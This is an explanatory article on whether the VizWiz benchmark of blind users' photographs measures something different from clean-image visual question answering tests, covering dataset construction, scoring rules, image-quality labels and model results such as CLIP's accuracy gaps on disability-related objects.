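# Do visual question answering benchmarks built on blurry, low-quality photographs such as VizWiz measure something different from clean-image benchmarks?

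## Clean-image benchmarks, VizWiz, and what "measuring something different" can mean

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. Researchers pursue it to measure how well computers interpret pictures and to build services for people who cannot see them. VizWiz, which grew out of such a service, is a public collection of photographs that blind people took with their phones, together with the questions they wanted answered. Many of the photographs are blurred, tilted or badly framed. Most other VQA tests use clear images that sighted people chose. Models have tended to score lower on VizWiz, but the lower scores are hard to interpret because the two kinds of test differ in much more than image sharpness.

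Vision-language models (VLMs) take an image and text as input and answer in text. Most have three parts, as Vo explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). A visual encoder cuts the image into small patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A fusion mechanism makes those numbers available to a language model, which represents the words of the question in the same numerical form. The language model then writes the answer piece by piece. If blur makes the encoder's numbers for a patch too similar to tell a 3 from an 8, the later parts cannot recover the digit, though the language model can still produce a fluent guess from the wording of the question.

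A VQA benchmark is a fixed set of images and questions with reference answers supplied by people, and a model's score is roughly the share of questions it gets right. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set the pattern in *VQA* by showing online crowd workers an image and telling them to write a question that would "stump this smart robot" but that any person looking at the picture could answer. Models could do well on that first dataset without using the images. Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", for example, scored 87% on those questions. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, therefore paired nearly every question with two similar images that had different answers. The resulting dataset, VQA 2.0, was the standard test for years.

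The person who wrote the VQA 2.0 question "How many propellers are there?" was looking at the propellers. The person who asked the VizWiz question "Please can you tell me what this item is?" could not see the item, a butternut squash, and wanted to know what it was.

### How clean benchmarks get their images

A clean-image benchmark is a test whose images somebody selected or made to be clear. VQA 2.0 takes its pictures from COCO, a collection of 328,000 photographs that Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched for pairs of objects such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone tends to return large, centred dogs. COCO pictures are therefore cluttered, and many objects in them are partly hidden. They count as clean because a sighted person looked at each photograph and thought it good enough to share. A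 blind photographer cannot make this judgement, which Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, describe as a built-in quality check that web images have already passed as "worthy to upload to the internet".

Later benchmarks added their own checks. For *MMBench*, a multiple-choice test of 3,217 questions, student volunteers collected more than 80% of the questions from the internet. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) then ran several VLMs over the whole set, inspected by hand the questions that every model got wrong, and dropped those with real errors. A photograph too blurred to support any answer would probably not have survived that inspection. *IMUG-Bench* (2026) also draws on Flickr, Unsplash and similar sites, reviews every image by hand, and keeps only those that pass its quality checks.

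Other benchmarks use images made for exams. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) takes its questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, and its images include charts, maps and chemical structures. It also has a second version of all 1,730 questions, for which annotators captured each question and its image together in a screenshot or photograph of a display.

Images made for a test need not be clean, however. *RealityBench* (2026) renders scenes of solar installation and vehicle repair through a simulated phone camera. In 15% of frames the camera focuses on the wrong place, and another 15% have hand shake. Some recent general tests have also moved towards realism, as *VisualNeedle* (2026) notes in its survey of the field, but their more realistic images have higher resolution and busier scenes, so they still differ from the tilted photographs in VizWiz.

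### From a phone application to a dataset

The VizWiz photographs come from a phone application that a research team released in May 2011, and were not designed as a test. A blind person could use the application to take a picture, record a spoken question about it, and get an answer from crowd workers or through channels such as Facebook, Twitter and email. In a year-long study, *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People*, Brady, Morris and colleagues (2013) counted 40,748 questions from 5,329 blind users. Over four years the totals reached 72,205 questions and 11,045 users.

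Gurari and colleagues released the public dataset in 2018, starting from the 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to share them. Crowd workers transcribed the recordings so that no one could identify users by voice, and the team removed metadata such as location from the image files. Reviewers then removed pictures that showed private information such as faces, addresses and bank details, and the team discarded questions with fewer than two words. The published dataset has 31,173 questions, each with ten new answers from crowd workers.

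Privacy reviewers removed 578 low-quality pictures because image processing might have revealed private details in them, and a further 725 complex scenes in which they suspected private information but could not find it. The public VizWiz photographs are therefore probably a little clearer and simpler than those users sent. The photographers also all used one application, and Cao, Seelman and colleagues (2022), in *What's Different between Visual Question Answering for Machine "Understanding" Versus for Accessibility?*, caution that such users are likely a small and unrepresentative part of the blind and low-vision population.

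### Three meanings of "different"

The claim that VizWiz measures something different from a clean-image benchmark can mean that (i) models score lower on it, (ii) models rank in a different order on it, or (iii) scores on it depend on an ability that the clean-image benchmark does not require. These claims need different evidence, but people often conflate them.

Lower scores are the easiest difference to show and the least informative, because any harder test produces them. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of answer options from four to ten, the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, fell from 64.7% to 54.0%. Much of that drop has nothing to do with vision, because guesses are less likely to be right with ten options.

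A drop in scores also does not show whether anyone would choose a different model. The table below gives invented scores, in percent, for three models on a clean-image test and two tests made of poor photographs.

| Model | Clean test | Photograph test P | Photograph test Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 55 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 53 |
| Average | 80 | 60 | 60 |

The models score 20 percentage points lower on average on both photograph tests than on the clean test. On test P every model loses the same amount and the order stays A, B, C, so a buyer who had seen only the clean scores would still pick the best model. On test Q the same buyer would pick A, which scores 17 points lower than B. The average drop therefore doesn't show whether the best model has changed.

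Real results show both patterns. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compares models on 50 photographs and 50 photorealistic renders of city scenes. Every model had lower agreement on the renders, but the ranking did not change. On MMMU-Pro, the order of two models reversed. With ten options and the question supplied as typed text, the open model VILA-1.5-40B scored 35.9% and the smaller InternVL2-8B scored 32.5%. When the same questions were placed inside the picture, VILA fell to 14.1% and InternVL2 to 25.4%.

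Two benchmarks can rank models differently by chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, the sampling error on the difference between two models that each score about 50% is roughly 2 points, so models a point or two apart may swap places. Matching rankings also don't prove that two tests measure the same ability. Larger models with more training data tend to be better at most things, so a reading test and a counting test could rank them identically. Researchers therefore also look at effective robustness, which is accuracy on the harder data beyond what a model's score on ordinary data would predict.

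The claim about abilities is the hardest of the three to establish. The MMMU-Pro reversal is suggestive because the questions, pictures and options stayed the same and only the presentation changed. Reading text from pixels, which the typed version does not require, is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found that most models could transcribe the embedded text well. They suspect that the added text makes the picture as a whole harder to interpret. With VizWiz, the two candidate abilities are getting information out of a degraded photograph and recognising that a photograph contains too little information for any answer, and clean benchmarks require little of either.

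### What else changes besides image quality

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Moving from VQA 2.0 to VizWiz is a distribution shift, and blur is only one part of it.

An early experiment shows how misleading the raw drop in accuracy can be. Gurari and colleagues ran models trained on VQA 2.0 on the VizWiz photographs and got an accuracy of about 14%. Models whose training had included VizWiz also scored only 22% to 32% on VQA 2.0, where the images are clear, and blur in the test pictures cannot explain that result. Gurari and colleagues attribute the 14% mainly to vocabulary. The models trained on VQA 2.0 could only choose from the 3,000 most common answers in their training data, and that list included just 824 of the 3,000 most common VizWiz answers. Current VLMs compose their answers freely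 and no longer face this obstacle, but the datasets still differ in the ways that produced it.

COCO and VizWiz differ in the objects they show. COCO's creators chose 91 kinds of object that a four-year-old would recognise, while VizWiz users photographed whatever they needed help with, often a package, a bottle or a piece of clothing. For *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers describe the VizWiz photographs, then compared the 3,000 most common words in those descriptions with the 3,000 most common in COCO's. Only 54.4% appeared on both lists. The study also suggests that poor quality is less widespread in VizWiz than its reputation implies, since only 9% of the pictures were judged too poor to describe by most of the workers who saw them.

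VizWiz users spoke their questions, so the transcripts include greetings, thanks and recordings that start late, such as "oven set to thanks?". They also could not see what they were asking about. In *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that about 26% of the answerable VizWiz questions they studied were some variant of "What is this?", whereas VQA 2.0 questions tend to name the thing in view, as in "Are these trains moving?". Vague wording can make a question harder even when the photograph is sharp, and it is not limited to blind users. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) builds a benchmark from under-specified questions posted with images on Korean forums.

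Zeng and colleagues also had crowd workers mark which skills, such as reading text, were needed for each of 22,204 answerable questions from VizWiz and 5,034 from VQA 2.0.

| Share of questions that need... | VizWiz | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 93.25% | 97.91% |
| Reading text | 45.33% | 5.72% |
| Recognising a colour | 22.06% | 16.70% |
| Counting | 1.49% | 16.56% |
| More than one of these skills | 62% | 37% |

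Questions that require reading text are about eight times as common in VizWiz as in VQA 2.0, while questions that require counting are about eleven times as common in VQA 2.0. A model that reads text badly would therefore lose far more points on VizWiz than on VQA 2.0, even if every VizWiz photograph were in focus.

Crowd workers judged 28.63% of VizWiz questions unanswerable from the photograph. In building VQA 2.0, by contrast, Goyal and colleagues told workers to pick an image only if the question made sense for it, so a question about what the woman is doing needed a picture with a woman in it. Poor image quality accounts for only part of the VizWiz figure. A user who asks for a carton's expiry date but photographs the wrong side gets no answer, even if the picture is sharp.

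A comparison of overall scores on two benchmarks mixes all of these differences. Cao and colleagues trained and tested seven model designs on both datasets, and the newest, from 2021, reached 71.6% on VQA 2.0 and 48.8% on VizWiz. The gap of nearly 23 points could come from blur, small print on packaging, vague questions or unanswerable ones, and the two scores aren't enough to tell how much each contributes. To isolate the effect of image quality, a study has to hold the other differences constant. Software can blur a clean image while the object, question and answer stay the same, although artificial blur may not resemble real blur. Comparing blind users' clear photographs with their flawed ones keeps the photographers and their way of asking the same, but the clear photographs may show easier things. No design controls for everything, so the first thing to check in any such study is what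 it held constant.

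## What the VizWiz test contains and how it is scored

Most studies of models on poor photographs report VizWiz accuracy as a single percentage. This score depends on which photographs the researchers published, how the ten crowd workers who answered each question phrased their answers, and how many questions have "unanswerable" as the correct answer. More than half of one typical 2018 model's score came from answering "unanswerable".

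### What the researchers removed

Gurari and colleagues started with 48,169 questions and removed 14,796 of them, or about 31%. Of those, 7,477 were recordings with fewer than two words. Crowd workers rejected another 4,626 because the photograph showed something private, and two experts from the team then removed 2,693 more.

In a trial, three experts reviewed the same 1,000 questions and between them marked 64 for removal, but 44 of those were marked by only one expert. They disagreed mostly about poor pictures and complex scenes, where they could not be sure whether anything private was visible. The team chose to err on the side of removal, and the trial led the experts to treat suspicious low-quality pictures as a separate category.

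The team's removal of 578 low-quality pictures probably had little effect on the test, since they accounted for 1.2% of the original questions. Even if all of them were unanswerable, restoring them would raise the unanswerable share only from 28.63% to about 30%. The privacy rules may have changed the test more, because they excluded prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail. A blind person may well want these read out, and blur easily makes their small print unreadable.

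These removals should have left 33,373 questions, but the final number is 31,173, and Gurari and colleagues do not explain the difference. They split the questions into 20,000 for training models, 3,173 for validation (checking a model during development) and 8,000 for the final test. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) lists 20,523, 4,319 and 8,000 questions for the slightly larger 2020 release, with 27% of the training questions and 32% of the validation questions unanswerable. The organisers keep the test answers secret, and researchers submit their models' answers to an online system for scoring. Some studies use the validation questions instead, so two VizWiz scores are comparable only if they come from the same release and the same split.

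### How an answer earns credit

The ten reference answers for each question come from crowd workers in the United States. Gurari and colleagues asked the workers for a brief phrase and told them that blind people had taken the pictures. Workers were to write "Unsuitable Image" if the photograph was too poor to answer the question, and "Unanswerable" if the answer was not in the picture. Both responses count as unanswerable. Workers who did not know something, such as a dog's breed, were to give their best guess. The reference answers are therefore sighted people's responses to the photograph, and nobody checked them against the actual object.

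Software then standardized the answers by converting them to lower case, turning number words into digits, removing punctuation, articles and filler words such as "is" and "with", and helping to correct spelling.

The scoring formula comes from Agrawal and colleagues' first VQA dataset. If *n* of the ten workers gave exactly the model's answer, the model's credit for that question is

accuracy = min(*n* / 3, 1)

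An answer gets full credit if at least three workers gave it, two thirds if two did, and one third if only one did. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. The official evaluation code applies this formula to every possible group of nine workers and averages the results, which lowers the credit to 0.9 for an answer that three workers gave and to 0.6 for an answer that two gave. The examples here use the simple version.

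One question in the validation set is "Can you tell me what this medicine is please?" Hugging Face's copy of the dataset, *VizWiz VQA*, lists the ten answers. Five workers wrote "night time", two wrote "unanswerable", and one each wrote "no", "night time medicine" and "night time cold medicine".

| Model's answer | Workers who gave it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| night time | 5 | 1 |
| unanswerable | 2 | 0.67 |
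| night time cold medicine | 1 | 0.33 |
| cold remedy for use at night | 0 | 0 |

"Night time cold medicine" is probably the most useful of these answers to someone holding the box, but it scores half as much as declining to answer.

The scoring is even stranger for a question about the expiry date on a bus pass. Six of the ten workers read the date as 8 July 2011, but they wrote it in four different ways, such as "jul 08 11" and "july 8 2011", and no version had more than two votes. Three workers wrote "unanswerable" and one wrote "blurry". A model that reads the date correctly from this difficult photograph therefore gets at most 0.67, while a model that answers "unanswerable" gets full credit.

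More than three workers agreed on the most popular answer for 72.83% of questions, exactly three agreed for 15.5%, and exactly two agreed for 9.67%. A model that always gave the most popular answer would therefore score about 95% by the simple formula and about 93% with the official averaging. For more than a tenth of the questions, no answer can get full marks under the simple formula. Hard-to-read photographs probably account for a good part of these questions, because people guess differently when they can't see well.

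Exact matching also seems to penalize better models more. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of how VLMs explain their answers, found that many of the GPT-4o answers marked wrong on VizWiz were valid, but the reference answers were too narrow to match them. This was less common for two smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (5 of 20 cases) and LLaVA-v1.5-7B (3 of 20). Twenty cases per model is a small sample, and the study accepted only the most common reference answer, which is stricter than the official formula. But a model that writes fuller and more specific answers is likely to lose points under either rule.

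### Where the points come from

Gurari and colleagues reported accuracy separately for four types of answer. The table below uses one of their fine-tuned models, which they trained first on VQA 2.0 and then on VizWiz. The points each type adds to the total are the model's accuracy on that type multiplied by the type's share of the questions.

| Answer type | Share of questions | Accuracy | Points added |
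|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 4.80% | 0.675 | 3.2 |
| Number | 1.69% | 0.220 | 0.4 |
| Unanswerable | 34.6% | 0.781 | 27.0 |
| Other (names, colours, text and the rest) | 58.91% | 0.275 | 16.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 46.8 |

The total is close to the 46.6% that Gurari and colleagues reported for the model. About 58% of the total comes from unanswerable questions, which make up only about a third of the test. On the "other" questions, whose answers tell a user what is in the picture, the model received a little over a quarter of the available credit.

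The unanswerable share is 34.6% in this breakdown and 28.63% elsewhere in the same study. The lower figure is the share of questions where at least half of the ten answers were "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image". The higher one probably includes questions where "unanswerable" was only the most common answer, as it was for the bus pass. Copies of the dataset can also differ on answer types. The Hugging Face copy labels the medicine question yes/no, apparently because the first of the question's ten answers is "no".

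Fine-tuning on VizWiz mostly taught this model when to answer "unanswerable". Its accuracy on unanswerable questions had been 7.0%. Fine-tuning raised its overall accuracy from about 14% to about 47%, and about three quarters of that gain came from unanswerable questions. Some of this gain probably reflects the difference in vocabulary between VQA 2.0 and VizWiz. A program that answered "unanswerable" to every question would score at least 29%, about twice the score of the VQA 2.0 models before fine-tuning.

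The mix of questions also affects the score. The fine-tuned model would score about 2.4 points higher overall on a test with 32% unanswerable questions (the validation share in the 2020 release) than on one with 27% (the training share), even if its accuracy on each type of question stayed the same.

Two models can reach the same total in opposite ways. The accuracies below are invented, and the shares are the real ones from 2018.

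| | Share of questions | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 34.6% | 95% | 20% |
| All other questions | 65.4% | 35% | 75% |
| Total | 100% | 56% | 56% |

Model D almost always notices when a photograph cannot support an answer, but it answers correctly on only about a third of the photographs that can. Model E reads usable photographs well but makes up an answer for four out of five unusable ones. This difference matters a great deal to a blind person trying to identify a box of pills, but the VizWiz total does not show it. On a clean-image benchmark with no unanswerable questions, model E would probably win easily. The two models could therefore rank differently on that benchmark and VizWiz entirely because of how often they decline to answer, even if they read blurry photographs equally well.

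Real models have had scores like model D's. An older leaderboard, HyperAI's *Visual Question Answering On Vizwiz 2020 Vqa*, lists HSSLab at 89.49% on unanswerable questions, 42.3% on "other" questions and 56.33% overall.

Spotting an unanswerable question requires looking at the picture, at least in part. Gurari and colleagues trained simple classifiers to do this and scored them by average precision, which would be about 0.3 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A classifier given only the question's wording scored 0.490, one given only the photograph scored 0.640, and one given both scored 0.717.

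### How many of the photographs are poor

Answers such as "unsuitable image" show that a photograph was not good enough for one question, but not what was wrong with it. To identify the flaws, researchers use a second set of labels, VizWiz-QualityIssues, which Chiu, Zhao and Gurari collected for 39,181 photographs (*Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, 2020). Users had sent 83% of these with a question and the rest only for a description.

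Five crowd workers looked at each photograph and could zoom, pan and rotate it. Each worker either described the picture in a sentence or pressed a button to report that its quality was too poor to recognise the content. The worker then ticked any flaws from a list, or "no issues". A label counted as valid if at least two of the five workers chose it.

| Label | Share of photographs | Of these, unrecognisable |
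|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | about 19% |
| No flaw | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| Blur | 41.0% | about 26% |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Something blocking the view | 3.6% | just over 40% |
| All photographs | 100% | 14.8% |

(The figures of 19% and 26% follow from the other shares that Chiu and colleagues published.)

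Bad framing affects more than half of the photographs, but people can still name something in most of those. Bad lighting and fingers over the lens are rare but do far more damage. Rotated photographs are less likely than average to be unrecognisable because a person can turn them round, though a model may not be able to. Flaws also occur together. For example, some photographs are both too dark and too bright because the phone's flash came on automatically in a dark room, without the blind photographer being able to tell.

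The shares of photographs labelled as badly framed and as having no flaw add up to 104%, so at least 4% carry both labels. This can happen because a photograph gets a label whenever at least two of the five workers choose it. If two workers tick "bad framing" and the other three tick "no issues", the photograph gets both labels. Chiu and colleagues report that 51.6% of the images have quality flaws, but that is the share without the "no flaw" label. The share with any flaw label is at least 55.6%, the share labelled as badly framed. Anyone who sorts VizWiz into clear and flawed photographs has to decide where to put those with both labels, which are likely to be the borderline cases.

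The 14.8% for unrecognisable photographs depends just as much on the rule for how many workers must give up on an image. In their captioning study, Gurari and colleagues reported that at least one of the five workers gave up on 31.5% of the photographs, at least two on 14.8%, at least three on 8.9%, and all five on 2.2%. The 9% quoted earlier for pictures that most workers found too poor to describe is the figure for at least three workers, so it is consistent with the 14.8%.

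A photograph can also be good enough to describe but too poor to answer the question asked about it. In the 2018 data, 28% of images had at least two "unsuitable image" answers among their ten, compared with the 14.8% that at least two of five workers found too poor to describe. Some of the difference arises because two votes out of ten is an easier threshold to meet than two out of five. The task probably explains some of the rest, since a worker can write "a bottle on a table" even if the bottle's label is unreadable.

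Chiu and colleagues also matched their labels to the VizWiz questions. When the photograph was unrecognisable, the question was unanswerable 58.7% of the time, about double the overall rate of 28.7%. The other 41% of these questions had an answer, because some questions, such as "What colour is this?", don't need a sharp picture. Only 30.2% of the unanswerable questions came with an unrecognisable photograph. In the other 70%, people could tell what the picture showed, but the answer was often missing from it or too small or blurred to read. Accuracy on unanswerable questions is therefore a poor measure of how a model copes with bad image quality.

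### Why automatic quality scores failed

Labelling 39,181 photographs by hand is slow and expensive, and programs that rate image quality already existed. Chiu and colleagues tried five of them on the whole collection. All five work without an undamaged original to compare against, which VizWiz photographs lack. Two (BRISQUE and NIQE) use image statistics chosen by hand, and three are neural networks trained on pictures that people had rated for quality.

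The programs did not work for this purpose. The scores of recognisable and unrecognisable photographs overlapped heavily on every scale, so no cut-off score could separate the two groups.

Chiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the programs were trained mostly on good photographs that software had damaged with compression, computed blur or random noise, which do not produce the same patterns as a shaking hand or a badly aimed camera. Second, the programs score image quality, which is different from whether people can recognize what a picture shows. A blurred photograph of a banana gets a low score even though anyone can see that it is a banana, and a sharp close-up of a plain surface may score well but show nothing that anyone can name.

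Chiu and colleagues did much better by training the last layers of an existing image-recognition network, ResNet-152, on their workers' judgements of whether each photograph was recognisable. The network found 75.1% of the unrecognisable photographs in its test set, compared with 14.6% for random guessing. So the pixels do contain the information needed to detect these photographs, and the older scores measured the wrong property. Those programs date from 2020 or earlier and newer ones may be better, but a researcher who wants to filter VizWiz by an automatic score should first check that score against the human labels.

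### Scores from 2018 to 2026

Gurari and colleagues measured human accuracy at 75% by scoring each of the ten workers' answers to a question against the other nine. Much of the shortfall probably comes from sighted people disagreeing over wording, or over whether a photograph supports an answer.

| Result | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers, 2018 | All questions | 75% |
| Best fine-tuned model, 2018 | Test questions | 47.5% |
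| PaLI, a model from Google | 2020 release | 73.3% |
| Best single model in a 2024 challenge entry | Test questions (development part) | 72.76% |
| Same entry, 33 models voting | Test questions (development part) | 76.00% |
| Same entry, 33 models voting | Test questions (standard part) | 75.54% |

For the 2024 entry, *Leveraging Large Vision-Language Models for Visual Question Answering in VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Le, Nguyen-Mau and colleagues fine-tuned four families of open VLMs on VizWiz and some counting questions from VQA 2.0, because VizWiz has few. Their best single model was a version of LLaVA-1.6. They submitted the most frequent answer from 33 fine-tuned models for each question, which added about 3 points.

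Matching the human figure from 2018 does not show that the entry sees as well as a person, because the formula rewards the phrase that most workers would choose. A model trained on 20,000 VizWiz questions can learn which phrases workers tend to use, and a vote among 33 models is a good way to find the most common one. A worker who writes "night time cold medicine" loses points for being specific. Le and colleagues also report only overall accuracy, so the rise from 47.5% to about 76% could have come from reading photographs better, declining to answer at the right moments, or both.

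The programme entries for the next two VizWiz challenges give no scores. Gurari and colleagues held a workshop on 12 June 2025 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and had another on the programme for 4 June 2026. Results from outside the 2026 challenge are much lower than the earlier challenge scores. *Visual Question Answering on VizWiz (val-lite)*, a page on Wizwand, which collects published benchmark results, has entries from February 2026 on a reduced validation set. Two configurations of the open model Qwen2.5-VL scored 53.7% and 42.38% there without the method under study, and another open model, InternVL3, scored 47.04%.

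The questions differ, and the models tested after 2024 were probably general ones with no extra training on VizWiz answers, which would account for much of the 19-point gap to the best single model of 2024. The gap therefore doesn't show that models got worse. Scores with and without VizWiz training should not be ranked together. The score without training is more relevant to how an ordinary VLM would treat a blind user's photograph, but it is also lowered most when a good answer is worded in the wrong way.

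### What the instruction to say "unanswerable" changes

Le and colleagues added the sentence "When the provided information is insufficient, respond with 'unanswerable'" to every question and asked for a single word or phrase. They illustrate this with the medicine question. Two of four models answered "night time", one answered "night tone" and one answered "unanswerable". The vote therefore produced "night time", which earns full credit. "Night tone", a small misreading, would have earned nothing, and "unanswerable" would have earned two thirds.

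They did not publish a run without the added sentence, so its effect on their score is unknown. *HalluPrism* (2026), a study of diagnosing VLM errors, gives models a similar instruction on the 4,319 validation questions.

The formula shows how much a score could depend on wording. Only the word "unanswerable" earns full credit for an unanswerable question. For the request "Please tell me what this is", eight workers answered "unanswerable", one answered "too blurry" and one answered "duffel bag". The reply "too blurry" also means that the question can't be answered, but it scores 0.33, the same as "duffel bag". A reply that explains that the photograph is out of focus and suggests taking another one scores 0. If the fine-tuned model of 2018 had recognised the same unanswerable questions but had always said so in different words, its total would have fallen from about 47% to about 20%.

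An untrained VLM could thus gain many points from one sentence in the prompt, without seeing any better. The sentence might also make a model decline to answer questions about photographs it could have read, which would lower its score on the other two thirds of the test. The total score combines both effects, so separating them requires accuracy by answer type.

Some studies have changed the scoring instead. *HalluPrism* merges variants of an answer before comparing answers. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) uses 600 VizWiz questions, 38% of which are unanswerable. It counts a model as declining if any sentence of its reply expresses an inability to answer, and it uses a language model to judge whether other replies agree with the reference answers. It reports declining and correctness separately, which would distinguish a model like D from a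 model like E.

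## The same models on blind users' photographs and on web photographs

The most direct way to compare VizWiz with clean-image tests is to run the same models on both. Researchers have done this since 2018, and models trained mainly on web images have usually scored lower on blind users' photographs. It is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from poor image quality, but two studies allow a rough estimate, and in both, flaws such as blur seem to account for less than half.

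### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

In 2018, models trained on VQA 2.0 did badly on VizWiz, and models trained on VizWiz did badly on VQA 2.0. Gurari and colleagues blamed the first failure mainly on vocabulary.

Their breakdown by answer type fits this explanation. Every model had "yes" and "no" among its possible answers, and one of the VQA 2.0 models scored 59.8% on the yes/no questions in VizWiz without having seen any VizWiz data. Fine-tuning raised this only to 67.5%. On questions that needed a name, a colour or some text, the same model scored 14.2%, and fine-tuning nearly doubled that to 27.5%. Guessing would score about half on the yes/no questions, so 59.8% is not a sign of good vision, but accuracy fell much further where the model lacked the words for the answer.

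Another result from 2018 suggests a difference that vocabulary can't explain. Two of the three designs used attention, which lets a model give more weight to some regions of an image than to others. Attention had brought clear gains on other VQA datasets, but on VizWiz the fine-tuned versions with attention scored 46.9% and 47.5%, against 46.6% without it. Gurari and colleagues suspect that attention helped little because many VizWiz photographs contain few objects. If they are right, an improvement that matters on busy web pictures can add almost nothing on a close-up of a tin, even a sharp one.

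### CLIP on blind users' photographs

A fairer comparison gives the model the possible answers, so that it can't fail just because it lacks a word. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) did this with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Developers train CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on pictures and captions from the web until a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its numbers with those of each candidate name ("mug", "keys", "remote control") and picks the closest. CLIP doesn't write answers, but LLaVA and several other VLMs use its image encoder, so they may share its weaknesses.

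Massiceti and colleagues used two collections from blind and low-vision people. ORBIT contains 3,822 phone videos of 486 objects, which 67 people filmed for an object-recognition application. VizWiz-Classification consists of VizWiz photographs with object labels. For comparison, the study used COCO and Open Images, two collections of web photographs.

Raw accuracy on these four collections would not be comparable, because choosing among 80 kinds of object is easier than choosing among 486. The team therefore drew a fixed number of small tasks from each collection. Every task had the same number of candidate objects and the same number of test pictures per object, and the team averaged the results over 80,000 to 100,000 pictures per collection.

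Across 25 variants of CLIP, which differed in size and training data, accuracy averaged 15.0 percentage points lower on the blind users' images than on the web images. The largest design (ViT-g/14), trained on about two billion picture-caption pairs, had the smallest gap, 6.7 points. A small design (ViT-B/32) trained on 14 million pairs had the largest, 22.8 points. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, but no variant did equally well on both kinds of image.

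Having the same number of options does not make the tasks equally hard. The team drew the candidate objects at random, and ORBIT's labels include "front door", "my front door" and "house door". Some of CLIP's mistakes on ORBIT may therefore be confusions between two names for much the same thing, which would be rare with COCO's 80 distinct categories.

### What the regression says about blur

Both of the blind users' collections have labels for quality flaws, so Massiceti and colleagues could estimate how much each flaw affected CLIP's accuracy. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a correct answer changes with each characteristic of a picture while the other listed characteristics stay the same. For each picture, they recorded a 1 or 0 for whether CLIP was right and for whether each flaw was present. For ORBIT, they also recorded whether the object was one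 that only blind people use.

The table gives the average loss for each flaw and the share of pictures that had it. The last column for each collection is the product of the two, a rough estimate of how much that flaw lowered average accuracy.

| Flaw | ORBIT: share | ORBIT: points lost when present | ORBIT: effect on average | VizWiz-Classification: share | VizWiz-Classification: points lost when present | VizWiz-Classification: effect on average |
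|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 32.5% | 11 | 3.6 | 37.6% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rotation | 15.6% | 9 | 1.4 | 16.5% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Something blocking the view | 13.1% | 9 | 1.2 | 2.1% | 14 | 0.3 |
| Bad lighting | 4.3% | 23 | 1.0 | 9.1% | 8 | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 7.2 | | | 2.7 |

The table leaves out bad framing because it went with higher accuracy on ORBIT but lowered accuracy on VizWiz-Classification. The ORBIT team had asked people to start each video close to the object and then move away, so the badly framed pictures were mostly close-ups, which are easier to recognise.

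Judging by the totals, the listed flaws explain perhaps half of a 15-point gap on ORBIT and considerably less on VizWiz-Classification. This estimate is rough, because the 15 points are an average over both collections and web photographs have some flaws too. Still, these figures don't easily support the conclusion that blind users' photographs are difficult mainly because they are blurred.

The most surprising result is that blur lowers scores by only 1 point on VizWiz-Classification, against 11 on ORBIT. A likely reason is that the two datasets were labelled differently. ORBIT objects were labelled by the people filming them, who knew what they were, so a frame can stay in the test even if nobody could recognise the object from it. A VizWiz photograph entered VizWiz-Classification only if several sighted people had named the object in it, which would have excluded the worst blurred pictures.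 Chiu and colleagues' labels imply that about a quarter of blurred VizWiz photographs are unrecognisable, so this selection could have removed much of the effect of blur. If so, the 1 point measures only the effect of blur mild enough for people to still recognise the object.

The regression held the listed characteristics constant but not the object itself, so if people tended to blur small objects, some of the difficulty of small objects would appear as an effect of blur. It also treated the 93,698 ORBIT frames as independent, although they come from fewer than 4,000 videos and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the estimates are less certain than the study's significance tests imply.

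### Objects and words that CLIP rarely met

Massiceti and colleagues also looked for causes other than image quality. They sorted ORBIT's objects into those that assist blind people, such as white canes and Braille displays, and ordinary objects, such as keys. Each test gave CLIP one target object and 19 ordinary ones to choose from. The videos showed the object either alone or among other items.

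| | Object alone | Among other items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Objects that only blind people use | 36.5% | 22.6% |

CLIP did worst on Braille note-takers, talking-book players and devices that signal when a cup is full. More training data raised accuracy on everything, but the gap between ordinary and disability objects stayed about the same. The team found that captions in three large training collections mentioned disability objects 16 to 17 times less often than ordinary ones, which is a probable reason for the gap.

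Their next experiment shows that CLIP could often distinguish these objects without using their names. They gave the system five example pictures of each object, averaged the image encoder's outputs for each set, and assigned each new picture to the nearest average. When the object appeared alone, accuracy rose to 86.2% for disability objects and 88.3% for ordinary ones, which almost closed the gap. When it appeared among other items, a gap of 14.6 points remained. CLIP's trouble with objects shown alone was therefore much the same as that of the 2018 VQA models, which could not produce the right word.

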